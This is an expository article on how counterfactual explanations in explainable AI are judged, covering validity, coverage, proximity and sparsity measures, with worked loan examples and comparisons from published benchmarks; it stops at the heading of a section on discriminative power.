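# Judging counterfactual explanations: why no single measure decides, and how methods score well on what they optimise

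## What a counterfactual explanation is and what is asked of it

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in an input for a machine-learning model to reach a different decision. Such explanations belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to people. They don't have to describe a model's inner workings, and in principle a method can produce them by treating the model as a black box, trying out inputs and observing the decisions. Researchers have published dozens of methods for producing them and agree that the altered input has to change the decision, but they disagree about what else it has to do and how to measure that.

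Suppose a woman who earns $12,000 a year and has other debts with her bank applies there for a loan, and the bank's model rejects her. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, a survey and benchmark of the methods, explains such a rejection using a hypothetical customer who earns $15,000, has no other debts with the bank, and is otherwise identical to her. The model grants this customer the loan. By convention, x is the real applicant and x' is the hypothetical one, called the counterfactual. The explanation is the list of differences between them: if she had earned $15,000 and had no other debts with the bank, she would have got the loan.

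Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought this form of explanation into the legal debate about automated decisions. Lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell held that it creates no legally binding right, but that a company could still tell people something useful without disclosing its algorithm. Their explanations take roughly this form: the model returned this score because these variables had these values, and if the variables had had those other values, with everything else unchanged, it would have returned that score. The technique is a little older. Guidotti credits Martens and Provost with what is probably the first proposal. In 2014 they explained a document's classification by searching for words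 whose removal would change it.

### Who wants one, and why

A person might want an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time. The loan applicant most likely wants the loan, so for her the counterfactual is advice. That advice may no longer hold if the bank replaces its model while she is still paying off her debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could bind itself by contract to honour the stated terms for a fixed period.

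To contest a decision, she may instead need to know which data to check. Perhaps the bank recorded her income wrongly. The GDPR lets her correct inaccurate data, but the bank has no duty to tell her which records influenced the decision, and she might have tens of thousands of items to check. If a counterfactual mentions income, she knows to look at that record, even if she couldn't raise her income.

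Developers and auditors can use counterfactuals to look for bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They chose data that tend to yield classifiers biased against Black students. For five students, they then asked what would have had to differ for the network to predict exactly the average grade. In the final version of the experiment, the counterfactuals for both Black students included a change of race to white. Because the search keeps changes small, this is good evidence that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score, even though the network was the same. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore no evidence that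 race played no part. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

The same counterfactual can be worthless to one person and valuable to another. As Guidotti points out, a woman who wants a loan can't use the information that the bank would have accepted a younger applicant. But that information matters a great deal to an auditor looking for age discrimination. A measure that penalises every change of age therefore suits the applicant and works against the auditor.

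### The properties people ask for

Validity requires that the model give x' the other decision. If the bank's model would still refuse a customer who earns $15,000 and has no other debts, the explanation is false.

Proximity and sparsity both concern the size of the change. Proximity is the distance between x and x', and smaller is better. A counterfactual with an income of $15,000 is closer to the applicant than one with an income of $40,000. Sparsity is the number of features that differ, and fewer is better. A counterfactual that requires only a raise is sparser than one that requires a raise and paying off debts.

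Plausibility is how well x' fits the model's training data. A customer with an income far above any in the data is implausible, and so is one whose values are each ordinary but don't occur together in any real customer. Actionability means that the change leaves alone whatever the applicant cannot alter, such as her age or country of birth. The usual check considers each feature separately, so it can miss impossible combinations. An applicant may be able to move to a certain town or take a certain job, but not both, and Guidotti found no method in his survey that dealt with such combinations.

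When a method returns several counterfactuals, diversity requires them to offer different options. An applicant has more choice if she is told that she could earn $15,000, own a car, or first pay back her debts than if she is told that she needs $15,000, $15,100, or $14,800. Stability, in Guidotti's sense, requires a method to give similar explanations to similar applicants who receive the same decision.

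Discriminative power is the hardest of these to define. For Guidotti, it means that the differences between x and x' help a person see why the model treats the two differently, clearly enough that a human would have classified them the same way. He concedes that this is subjective and hard to quantify without experiments on people. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) instead defines it geometrically, saying that x' should lie in a region where the wanted class dominates. In the loan case, the model should accept most of the customers who resemble x'.

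Papers use these terms inconsistently. Some authors use "feasibility" to mean plausibility, while others use it to mean actionability. Guidotti calls sparsity "minimality". Stability can mean that similar applicants get similar advice, but *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "stability at execution time" for the requirement that a counterfactual still works if the person carries it out slightly inexactly, say by reaching $14,900 rather than $15,000.

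Researchers also check different properties. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, covers validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. The *Generalized-Bayes* paper also uses four measures, but includes robustness to inexact execution instead of sparsity. Both lists are reasonable, but a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Four ways to find a counterfactual

Guidotti sorts the methods by how they find x'. The largest family, about half of the sixty or so entries in his taxonomy, treats the task as an optimisation problem. The designer combines the goals for the explanation into a single number, the loss, and an algorithm adjusts x' to make it as small as possible. The loss of Wachter and colleagues combines the gap between the model's output and the target output with the distance from x to x'. Their algorithm starts from a random x' and increases the weight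 on the gap until the output is close enough to the target. Later methods add terms for other goals, such as plausibility or diversity.

Heuristic search improves x' in local steps. It is usually faster but doesn't guarantee the best available result. One method, Growing Spheres, generates random variants of the applicant within a ball around her. It halves the radius until no variant inside the ball would get the loan, then returns to the previous radius and picks the nearest variant that would get it.

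Instance-based methods select a counterfactual from existing data. The simplest returns the known customer most similar to the applicant among those the model accepts. Because that customer is real, the method needs almost no extra work to make the counterfactual plausible, but the customer may differ from the applicant in many features, including ones she cannot change, such as her age. The method can replace the values of those unchangeable features with her own, but the result no longer describes a real customer, so the method has to run the model again to check that it still accepts the altered profile.

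The remaining family trains a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of simple tests, to imitate the black box. Every path through the tree that ends in "grant the loan" is a list of conditions, and the method gives priority to paths where the applicant has few conditions left to meet. Because the tree only imitates the black box, the method still has to try each candidate on the black box itself.

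### What "minimal" leaves open

Guidotti's formal definition requires the black box to give x' a different decision from the one it gave x, and the difference between x and x' to be minimal. He deliberately leaves "minimal" undefined because its meaning depends on the setting.

Suppose the loan applicant could get the loan either by raising her income to $15,000 or by clearing her debts and acquiring a car. Raising her income is the smaller change if we count features, since it changes one instead of two. But clearing her debts and acquiring a car may be the smaller change if we weight each feature by the effort of changing it. The definition doesn't say which sense of "minimal" to use.

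Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, and note that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between possible worlds without reaching a consensus. In their law-school experiment, changing the distance measure changed the explanation, even with the same student, network and target. The student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With a distance that sums raw squared differences, the counterfactual cut his grade average to 1.5 and his exam score only to 38.4. With a distance that scales each difference by how much that feature typically varies, it left his grade average unchanged and cut his exam score to 34. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals where one might mislead, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose which ones to give.

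*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same split among current methods. Some minimise the set of changed features, while others allow broader changes as long as the overall shift is small. Methods in the second group use different distances, which may yield different explanations.

On real loan data, counterfactuals vary widely. Guidotti trained a neural network on the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan cases, and picked one applicant the network refused, a 24-year-old man who rented his home, did skilled work and wanted a 20-month loan. He requested three counterfactuals from each of ten methods.

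- A brute-force search, which tries out changes to one or two features at a time, answered that the man should have no telephone (twice), or that he should have a co-applicant.
- A nearest-neighbour method changed only the length of the loan, to about 33 months or about 57.
- DiCE, an optimisation method designed for diversity, changed five features even in its shortest answer, among them his age, from 24 to about 35 and a half.
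- Three other optimisation methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, found nothing.

Three of the methods changed only whether the man has a telephone, which is not on Guidotti's list of things a person cannot alter. This is bizarre advice for someone who wants a loan, but a developer would want to know why the network's decision depends on it. Judging by eye, Guidotti tentatively preferred the answers from Growing Spheres as varied, fairly minimal and actionable, although one of them has the man find a co-applicant and become unemployed.

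### The claim to be tested

Stefanowski, a computer scientist at Poznan University of Technology, concludes that there is no single best method and that, beyond checking validity, there are no clear guidelines for using any single measure. Designers build methods to satisfy particular measures, most visibly in optimisation methods, which include the criteria in the loss function. Papers that introduce a new method then generally report that it beats older ones on selected measures. Some measures, such as proximity and sparsity, are related, but many are not aligned and some contradict one another.

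*CounterFlowNet* (2026) provides some support for this. It weights validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity separately, and in its experiments, lowering the weight on plausibility improves proximity and sparsity but makes plausibility worse. In Guidotti's earlier benchmark, too, no method provided every desirable property at once.

Still, Stefanowski's argument takes up about a page of a workshop paper and rests on earlier surveys and experiments, some of them by his own group. He also recommends pooling the counterfactuals of several methods and choosing among them by several criteria, and the case for doing so is stronger if no single method wins. Each part of his claim could be wrong independently of the others. Two measures might conflict by definition, or only on certain data and with certain models, and the second would be a much weaker finding. If methods win because they optimise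 the measures used to judge them, their lead should shrink on measures they weren't designed around. And the lack of guidelines would matter less if the people who receive these explanations turned out to prefer the ones that some existing measure already ranks first.

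## Validity and coverage: the one agreed check and what it leaves open

Checking whether a counterfactual is valid takes one query to the model. Let b(x) be the black box's decision for input x. A counterfactual x' passes the untargeted test if b(x') ≠ b(x). It passes the targeted test if b(x') = y', where y' is the decision the person asked for. If a bank can only grant or refuse a loan, the two tests are the same. If it can also refer an application to a clerk, a counterfactual that gets the applicant referred passes the untargeted test but still leaves her without a loan.

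With n possible decisions, n − 1 satisfy the untargeted test and only one satisfies the targeted one. Smyth and Keane (2021) chose a strict version in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*. Their method builds x' from a real case in another class and accepts it only if the model puts it in the same class as that case.

Most authors report the fraction of counterfactuals that pass the validity check, according to an online catalogue of evaluation measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). For text, *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists a validity measure called "flip rate" among the common metrics.

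Validity is the one measure everybody accepts because it follows from the definition of a counterfactual. Testing it also requires no distance measure, feature weights or judgement about which customers are realistic, so two researchers with the same model and x' must get the same answer.

### Degrees of validity

Some authors grade validity instead of using a yes-or-no test. The DFKI catalogue lists two graded versions. One is the model's confidence in the target class at x'. The other is the distance between the probability the model gives that class and the probability asked for. Suppose the bank's model approves anyone it scores above 50%. A customer at 51% and another at 95% both pass the yes-or-no test, but the second does better on the graded ones.

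It is debatable whether the second customer makes a better explanation. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced DiCE, argues that x' only has to be on the right side of the threshold. Pushing the model's output closer to certainty requires larger changes to the person's features.

A counterfactual that only just passes may fail once the bank replaces its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for neural networks and then tested them on 200 altered versions of each network, some retrained on resampled data and some with a different architecture. On HELOC, a credit data set, 99.9% of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues were valid for the original network, but those valid ones survived only 52.1% of the alterations on average. RobX moves a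 counterfactual until the model's confidence in the target class is high and steady all around it. In its stricter setting, its counterfactuals survived 100.0% of the alterations but were about three times as far from the original inputs. A graded measure of validity therefore rewards something useful, but someone has to decide how much extra distance it is worth.

When the model predicts a number, validity is a matter of degree. For such tasks, *CEL* requests an increase of 20% of the target's range and measures validity as the average gap between the model's prediction for x' and the requested value. Both methods it tests miss by about 0.1 on targets that run from 0 to 1, which is half of the requested increase. Whether that counts as success depends on how large a gap is tolerated, and the definition of a counterfactual doesn't specify this.

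### Why validity ranks so little

The model's decision boundary separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses. Every accepted input is a valid counterfactual for every refused applicant. This includes a customer who earns slightly more than the applicant, a millionaire who is nothing like her, and an input with a tiny, meaningless change that happens to flip the model's decision.

Methods therefore often tie on validity. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), every method reached 100% validity except the one by Wachter and colleagues, which averaged 84.6%. This result identifies one weak method but does not rank the rest. On a diabetes data set, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that eight of the nine configurations they tested returned a valid counterfactual for every input, but the average distances of those eight ranged from 0.276 to 2.316, more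 than an eightfold difference.

One of the eight was a plain nearest-neighbour lookup, which Kostrzewa and Zięba included as a baseline. It also had full validity and coverage on their other three data sets. The lookup returns a known case that the model already places in the desired class, so it can hardly fail as long as the data contain such a case. A more sophisticated method can at best match it on these two measures.

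### Averages over different people

Validity alone can hide failures. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, defines it as the number of counterfactuals with the desired class divided by the number generated. A method that returns one valid counterfactual for one applicant and nothing for the other 99 has a validity of 100% under this definition. Its coverage, the share of inputs for which it returns a valid counterfactual, is 1%.

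Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and found coverage results reported for only 22%, under differing definitions. Kostrzewa and Zięba, for example, count any altered input that a method returns, valid or not. By that count, ROAR-LIME has 100% coverage on a wine quality data set, although only 72.8% of what it returns is valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report both rates, and also the product of the two with the share of valid counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. For ROAR-LIME that share is high, at 93.1%, but the product is 67.8%, below the 82.0% of the nearest-neighbour lookup.

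Low coverage also distorts the other measures. Researchers usually average proximity over only the inputs for which a method succeeded, so each method's average covers a different set of people. Applicants far from approval need a larger change than those just short of it, whatever the method. If a method tends to fail on applicants far from approval, its average leaves out those large distances.

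Suppose two methods try to explain the refusals of five applicants. The first two applicants are close to approval and the other three are far from it. The numbers are invented distances from each applicant to her counterfactual.

| Applicant | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | none found | 1.5 |
| 4 | none found | 1.8 |
| 5 | none found | 2.0 |
| Average over own successes | 0.7 | 1.3 |
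| Average over applicants 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Method B is closer than Method A for both of the applicants for whom A finds a counterfactual. A appears almost twice as close on average only because B's average also includes the three difficult applicants, for whom A found none.

Published tables contain rows with this problem. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, compared nine methods on several data sets. On the German credit data, a method called CEM has the best proximity, 0.62. Its coverage is 0.13, and with 100 test applicants this means that the 0.62 describes about 13 people. DiCE, with a proximity of 1.69, found a counterfactual for all 100. The two averages aren't comparable, though the row doesn't prove that CEM is worse, because CEM might also have been the closest on those 13. (A different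 table in the paper gives CEM one valid counterfactual per German applicant, which contradicts the 0.13. The candidate counts there match those for another data set, FICO, to the last digit, so a copying error seems likely.)

On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, ActionableRecourse has the best proximity (0.07), sparsity and discriminative power in the table, but its coverage is listed as 0.00. Proximity can't be calculated unless the method finds at least one counterfactual. With 250 test inputs, one success gives a coverage of 0.004, which rounds to 0.00, while two would round to 0.01. The whole row therefore seems to describe one person. Stępka and colleagues average each method's ranks over seven measures, including coverage, and ActionableRecourse still ranks ahead of three other methods, one of which has a coverage of 0.98.

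*CEL* acknowledges the issue by saying that AReS, a method that looks for rules covering a whole population, produces closer counterfactuals "when successful". AReS has a validity of 0.17 on an income data set.

The same effect can make an improved method look worse. One version of the method that Smyth and Keane study copies its changes from a single pair of similar real cases with different classes. A second version can also borrow values from neighbouring cases. It finds counterfactuals for many more inputs, but its average relative distance is worse, which Smyth and Keane attribute to the larger number of valid counterfactuals in the average. But when they let the method draw on many pairs instead of one, both coverage and relative distance improved.

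One fix is to compare methods only on inputs where all of them succeed, which works for two methods with decent coverage. But it discards the difficult inputs, where good methods might differ most, and a single method with low coverage can leave too few inputs to compare any of them. On COMPAS, including ActionableRecourse would leave at most one person in the comparison.

*TabChange* (2026) instead compares methods one input at a time. A method gets credit for an input if its counterfactual satisfies constraints mined from the data and no competitor has a closer one that also satisfies them. In the invented example, if all the counterfactuals satisfied the constraints, B would score five out of five and A would score zero. This approach rightly counts failures against a method, but a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and adding another competitor can change every method's score. *TabChange*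 also calls its winning counterfactuals "valid", so its "Valid Counterfactual Rate" doesn't measure validity in the usual sense.

### Why there is no counterpart to fidelity

Other kinds of explanation have something closer to a main score. A surrogate explanation is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that approximates the black box. Its fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same output. Stefanowski gives fidelity as an example of the guidance that counterfactuals lack.

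The difference comes from how many inputs each explanation covers. A surrogate makes a prediction for every input, so its score is the share on which it matches the black box, which might be 80% or 95%. A counterfactual covers one point, x', where the model either decides differently or does not. If it does, someone must still judge whether x' is near enough to the applicant, realistic enough and useful enough to her, and the black box's outputs cannot be used to check that. The DiCE paper comes nearest to a fidelity score by training a very simple classifier on x and its counterfactuals and checking how well it imitates the model near x. This requires choosing, among other things, which classifier to train and how far from x to test it.

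Stefanowski warns that high fidelity can mislead, citing experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explanations missed some important features as the number of features grew. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the DFKI catalogue, sorts measures from 362 publications and treats fidelity as one of seven desirable qualities in an explanation. It found no consensus on metrics for explanations in general. The problem is worse for counterfactuals, because their one undisputed measure no longer distinguishes between methods once they are competent.

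### Validity and coverage as a minimum

Validity and coverage can be well defended as minimum requirements that a method must meet before it is compared on anything else, rather than as ways to pick the best method. An applicant who follows an invalid counterfactual will make the changes and be refused again, and an applicant for whom the method finds nothing has no explanation. Proximity and plausibility can't make up for either failure. A coverage requirement would also have kept the COMPAS row out of the ranking.

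*NICE* (2021) argues for full coverage. Its method starts from existing cases and has 100% coverage by construction. When the model was a neural network, one competitor had 32.4% coverage, and most of the others had between 62.7% and 78.4%. *NICE* argues that such gaps make a method unusable in many real applications, since nobody can predict which people will get no explanation. This emphasis fits Stefanowski's complaint, because the paper's own method can't fail on coverage, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. *NICE* also allows a sensible exception. A lender may only need to explain refusals, so a method that covers all refusals is enough even if it often fails on approvals.

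Keane and colleagues propose that coverage count only "good" counterfactuals, which for now they roughly define as those that change at most three features. The nearest-neighbour lookup would then lose its perfect score on most data, because two real cases rarely differ in so few features. Coverage would start to separate competent methods, but only because it would include a sparsity limit, and someone who cares more about the size of the changes than their number has no reason to accept that limit.

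A method also does not have to meet the minimum alone. A bank that pools several methods, as Stefanowski recommends, could use CEM for the 13 or so applicants it can serve and other methods for the rest. A method's low coverage then does no harm as long as the pool covers every applicant. But the bank will often have several valid counterfactuals for the same applicant, and it cannot use validity to choose between them.

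## Proximity and sparsity: how each is computed and when they disagree

The obvious way to choose between several valid counterfactuals is to pick the one that requires the least change from the applicant. This means adding up changes measured in different units, such as dollars of income and months of loan term. Here, Δⱼ is the size of the change in feature j, ignoring its direction, and Σ is the sum over all features.

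| Measure | Formula | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (Manhattan distance) | Σ Δⱼ | little change in total |
| L2 (Euclidean distance) | √(Σ Δⱼ²) | no single large change |
| MAD-scaled L1 | Σ Δⱼ / MADⱼ | changes in features that typically vary a lot |
| Range-scaled L1 | Σ Δⱼ / (maxⱼ − minⱼ) | changes in features with a wide gap between their extremes |
| Count of changed features | number of features with Δⱼ > 0 | leaving most features alone |

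The count measures sparsity and the others measure proximity. MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, which is the median of the distances between each customer's value and the feature's median in the training data. Wachter and colleagues proposed MAD-scaled L1 as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the task and the person. The range-scaled version, averaged over the features, is called Gower distance.

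The DFKI catalogue lists several more measures. Mahalanobis distance accounts for which features vary together. Quantile shift measures a change by how far it moves a person in the ranking, so a raise counts for more if it takes her past many other customers.

### One refusal and three ways out

Suppose the bank's model is linear, meaning that it adds up points for each feature, and the applicant is 3 points short. Each extra $1,000 of income gives 1 point, and each month less of loan duration gives 0.5. In the bank's data, income has a MAD of $2,000 and a range of $100,000, while duration has a MAD of 6 months and a range of 60. (All these numbers are invented.) She could do any of the following:

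- A: raise her income by $3,000
- B: shorten the loan by 6 months
- C: raise her income by $1,500 and shorten the loan by 3 months

Each option gives her exactly 3 points, so all three are valid.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-scaled L1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | B |
| MAD-scaled L2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | C |
| Range-scaled L1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.065 | A |
| Features changed | 1 | 1 | 2 | A and B tie |

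Every option comes first on some measure. The two L1 rows disagree only because they weight a month differently against income. With MAD scaling, 6 months count as much as $2,000 of income, so a month counts as about $333. With range scaling, 60 months count as much as $100,000, so a month counts as about $1,667. In the model, shortening the loan by a month and earning $500 more each add half a point. Shortening the loan is therefore the smaller change under MAD scaling, and earning more is the smaller change under range scaling.

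The distances differ so much because the income range is 50 times the income MAD, while the duration range is only 10 times the duration MAD. A few very rich customers would be enough to cause this. If an even richer one opened an account, the income range would grow, and every raise would look smaller on the range-scaled measure, although no raise would be easier to get. The MAD would hardly change, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues chose it.

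But the MAD also depends on who the bank's customers are. Suppose a second bank uses the same model, but its customers' incomes have a MAD of $4,000. Option A's distance is now 0.75, B's is still 1.0 and C's is 0.875, so A is the closest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give an example in which scaling by the data makes an additional year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of annual income at one lender and $10,000 at another. They call scaling by the data alone "somewhat arbitrary" from the viewpoint of the person who has to act.

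Leaving the features unscaled is worse, because the ranking then depends on the units. In dollars and months, the raw L1 distances are 3,000 for A, 6 for B and 1,503 for C. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars, the distances become 3, 6 and 4.5, and the closest counterfactual changes from B to A.

### Why L1 concentrates changes and L2 spreads them

Option B shortens the loan by 6 months, a MAD-scaled distance of 1.0. If the applicant instead shortens it by 5.4 months and earns $300 more, she still gets 3 points. In MAD units, these changes are 0.9 and 0.15. Their L1 distance is 1.05, which is farther than option B, but their L2 distance is √(0.81 + 0.0225), or about 0.91, which is closer.

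Under L1, each further unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however much the feature has already moved. The distance is therefore smallest when the whole change goes into whichever feature gives the most points per unit of distance. L2 squares the changes, so a small change to an untouched feature adds almost nothing to the distance, and trimming a large change reduces it a lot. In the example, the L2 optimum is to earn about $923 more and shorten the loan by about 4.2 months, at a distance of 0.83.

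The linear case partly answers whether measures conflict by definition or only on certain data. With a linear model and no limits on the changes, the L2-nearest counterfactual changes every feature that influences the score, so L2 proximity and sparsity conflict whenever two or more features have influence. L1 proximity and sparsity don't conflict in that setting, because changing one feature is enough to reach the L1 optimum, although the number of changed features doesn't determine which one to change.

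When changes are limited, L1 can also conflict with sparsity. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) calls L1 a natural choice because it minimises the number of modified features, but L1 only tends to do this. Suppose the bank won't shorten the loan by more than 3 months, which rules out B. The best counterfactual by MAD-scaled L1 is now C, at 1.25, although A needs only one change and C needs two.

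In practice the scaling can matter more than the choice between L1 and L2. Another student in the law-school experiment of Wachter and colleagues had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The unscaled squared distance gave him an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. After scaling by the standard deviation, the squared distance gave 2.9 and 34.1. MAD-scaled L1 gave 2.7 and 34.9. Going from squares to L1 tidied away a grade change of 0.2, whereas scaling replaced one explanation with a completely different one. (The scaled formula, as printed, divides each squared difference by the standard deviation and not by its square, so it still depends somewhat on the units. This may be a slip.)

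### When the MAD is zero

If more than half of the customers share the same value of a feature, that value is the median and most deviations from it are zero, so the MAD is zero too. The MAD-scaled formula then divides by zero. This happens with every yes/no feature unless the data split exactly evenly, and with amounts that are usually zero. Race in the law-school data is coded 0 or 1. Unless exactly half of the students were Black, the formula as Wachter and colleagues print it gives no usable distance for the changes of race in their own counterfactuals.

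The result depends on the software. If it treats the distance for any change to that feature as infinite, no counterfactual can ever change it. Suppose 60% of the bank's customers have no other debts there. An applicant whose debts led to her refusal would never learn that she could clear them, because most customers have none. If the software instead drops the feature from the sum, changing it adds nothing to the distance, and explanations may include unnecessary changes to it.

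A designer can fall back on the standard deviation, which is zero only if everyone has the same value. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) calls it a sensible choice for one kind of model it covers. But the standard deviation is more sensitive to outliers than the MAD, and using it for some features and the MAD for others again changes the features' relative weights.

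### Adding categories to numbers

Categories such as housing or the purpose of a loan can't be subtracted from one another. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper behind DiCE, sets the distance to 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't. It rejects counting a change as smaller when the new category is common in the data, because a degree is hard to get however many people have one.

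*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) describes adding the numerical and categorical distances, sometimes with weights, as common practice. Guidotti averages each kind before adding them:

d(x, x') = (1/n) Σ Δⱼ / MADⱼ + (1/c) × (number of categories changed)

Here n is the number of numerical features, c is the number of categorical ones, and the sum runs over the numerical features only. A change of category adds 1/c to the distance, and moving a numerical feature by one MAD adds 1/n, so one change of category counts as much as moving a numerical feature by n/c MADs. Guidotti's version of the German credit data has 7 numerical and 13 categorical features, so a change of category counts as much as 0.54 MADs. His version of COMPAS has 7 and 3, so it counts as much as 2.3 MADs. Relative to a numerical change, a change of category therefore counts more than four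 times as much in COMPAS as in the German credit data, only because the two data sets have different numbers of each kind of feature. The DiCE paper avoids this by reporting the numerical and categorical distances separately, which gives two scores instead of one.

Methods that can't handle categories need one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes/no column. This encoding turns the 20 features of the German data into 61 columns. A move from renting to owning a home switches one column off and another on, so the raw L1 distance over the columns is 2 even though only one feature changed.

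### What the count ignores

The count's main advantage is that it needs no scaling, so it is the same whether amounts are in dollars, cents or thousands of dollars. But it ignores the size of a change, so a raise of $3,000 and a raise of $300,000 both count as one. It also takes only whole numbers, so it often produces ties, like the one between A and B.

Counting the changed features treats every feature the same, whether it is a telephone or a university degree. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* criticises earlier methods for being limited to this count, which doesn't allow features to be weighted differently. The usual argument for the count, given in *P²CE* (2026), is that moderate changes to a few features may be more feasible than small changes to very many. Whether people find shorter explanations more useful has to be tested experimentally. *P²CE* itself treats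 the number of changes, the average change and the largest single change as separate costs.

Sparsity counts a numerical feature as changed even when the change is tiny, such as a $2 increase in the applicant's income. After its search, DiCE can reset small numerical changes to their original values as long as the model's decision stays the same. Readers also have to check how a paper reports sparsity, because Guidotti gives the share of features changed, so lower is better, while the DiCE paper gives the share left unchanged.

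### A distance is a judgement about cost

Each formula fits a different relation between effort and the size of a change. The count fits cases where changing a feature takes the same effort however much it changes. L1 fits cases where every unit of change takes the same effort. L2 fits cases where each further unit takes more effort than the last, which is why two moderate changes beat one large change in the example. This is realistic for overtime, since the tenth extra hour is harder than the first, but less realistic where getting started is the hard part, as with finding a new job.

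The scale of each feature determines how much a change in it adds to the distance. The usual methods divide by the MAD, which assumes that a feature that varies a lot between customers is easy for one customer to change. Age varies a lot between customers, but none of them can choose to change it. Barocas and colleagues propose that the most sensible measure is the money, effort or time a change would take, and point out that this differs from person to person. If the applicant's employer has already promised her a raise, A requires nothing more from her. If she can't afford higher monthly payments, B may be out of reach, whatever its distance.

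Real actions also change several features at once. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, someone who raises his income by changing jobs resets his length of employment, so the model may still reject him. If he waits for a raise instead, his length of employment also grows, and he may need a smaller increase in income than the explanation specified. A formula that adds up separate changes can't represent either case.

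*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that relying on any distance may be unsound if what people want from a counterfactual doesn't fit the mathematical properties of distances. For example, distances are symmetric, so going from $12,000 to $15,000 counts the same as going back, but losing $3,000 of income is much easier than gaining it. The paper concedes that designing a replacement is no easier than finding a suitable distance.

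Asking the applicant seems the best remedy. The DiCE paper treats an interface where users enter their own preferences across features as the ideal solution, and scales all features to between 0 and 1 only as a default. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can spell out every constraint that matters to them. Their doubt is fair, but even a rough statement such as "I can't shorten the loan" gives the bank information that no statistic about its other customers contains.

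Someone who contests a decision is looking for errors in her data, so a distance that measures effort doesn't suit her purpose. Wachter and colleagues defend L1 as a reasonable model of such errors. Using L1 corresponds to assuming that errors in different records are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are rarer than small ones. The nearest counterfactual is then the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision. This justification doesn't extend to the MAD, which measures how much customers differ from one another, not how often their data is entered incorrectly.

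### Does the choice matter in practice?

The choice of distance seems to have made little difference in Guidotti's benchmark. He also tried combining Euclidean, cosine and mean-absolute-deviation distances for the numerical features with three ways of comparing categories, and using Euclidean distance for all features. The results were "comparable", so he printed only those for the mixed distance above.

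This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint. If every change of distance reordered the methods, he would have noticed. But he gives no figures for the alternatives, and his list doesn't include a range-scaled distance, which reversed the order of A and B. His printed results are also averages over 100 test cases for each combination of four data sets and two models.

Averages can hide disagreements between distance measures about individual applicants. Suppose two applicants are both in the position of the woman above. One method tells the first to raise her income (A) and the second to shorten her loan (B), and a rival method swaps the advice. Both methods average 1.25 by MAD-scaled L1 and 0.065 by range-scaled L1, so it would be right for a benchmark to report them as comparable. Yet for each applicant, the two measures disagree about which method gave her the closer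 counterfactual.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make predictions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and then to change the input so that the prediction would flip. For each change that did flip the prediction, they measured how much larger it was than the smallest change that would have done so, as a fraction of the largest distance in the data. They repeated the test for Llama 3.3 70B on the house data with four different distance measures.

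| Distance | Excess, no request for a small change | Excess, smallest change requested | Valid answers, smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 0.139 | 0.031 | 15.2% |
| MAD-scaled L1 | 0.140 | 0.017 | 12.7% |
| L2 scaled by standard deviation | 0.103 | 0.0001 | 11.9% |
| Semantic (similarity of the texts) | 0.585 | 0.128 | 11.9% |

Without the request for a small change, every answer was valid. In every row, the model overshoots when left to itself, and when asked for the smallest change it usually fails to change its prediction at all. The overshoot is about four times as large under the semantic distance as under Gower, but the pattern holds under both because the behaviour is so extreme. On the house data, models often pushed every feature to its maximum or minimum, and an answer like that is far from the original by any reasonable distance. Options A, B and C are all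 modest changes, so which one is closest depends on the distance used.

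## Discriminative power: two measures under one name, and their conflict with proximity

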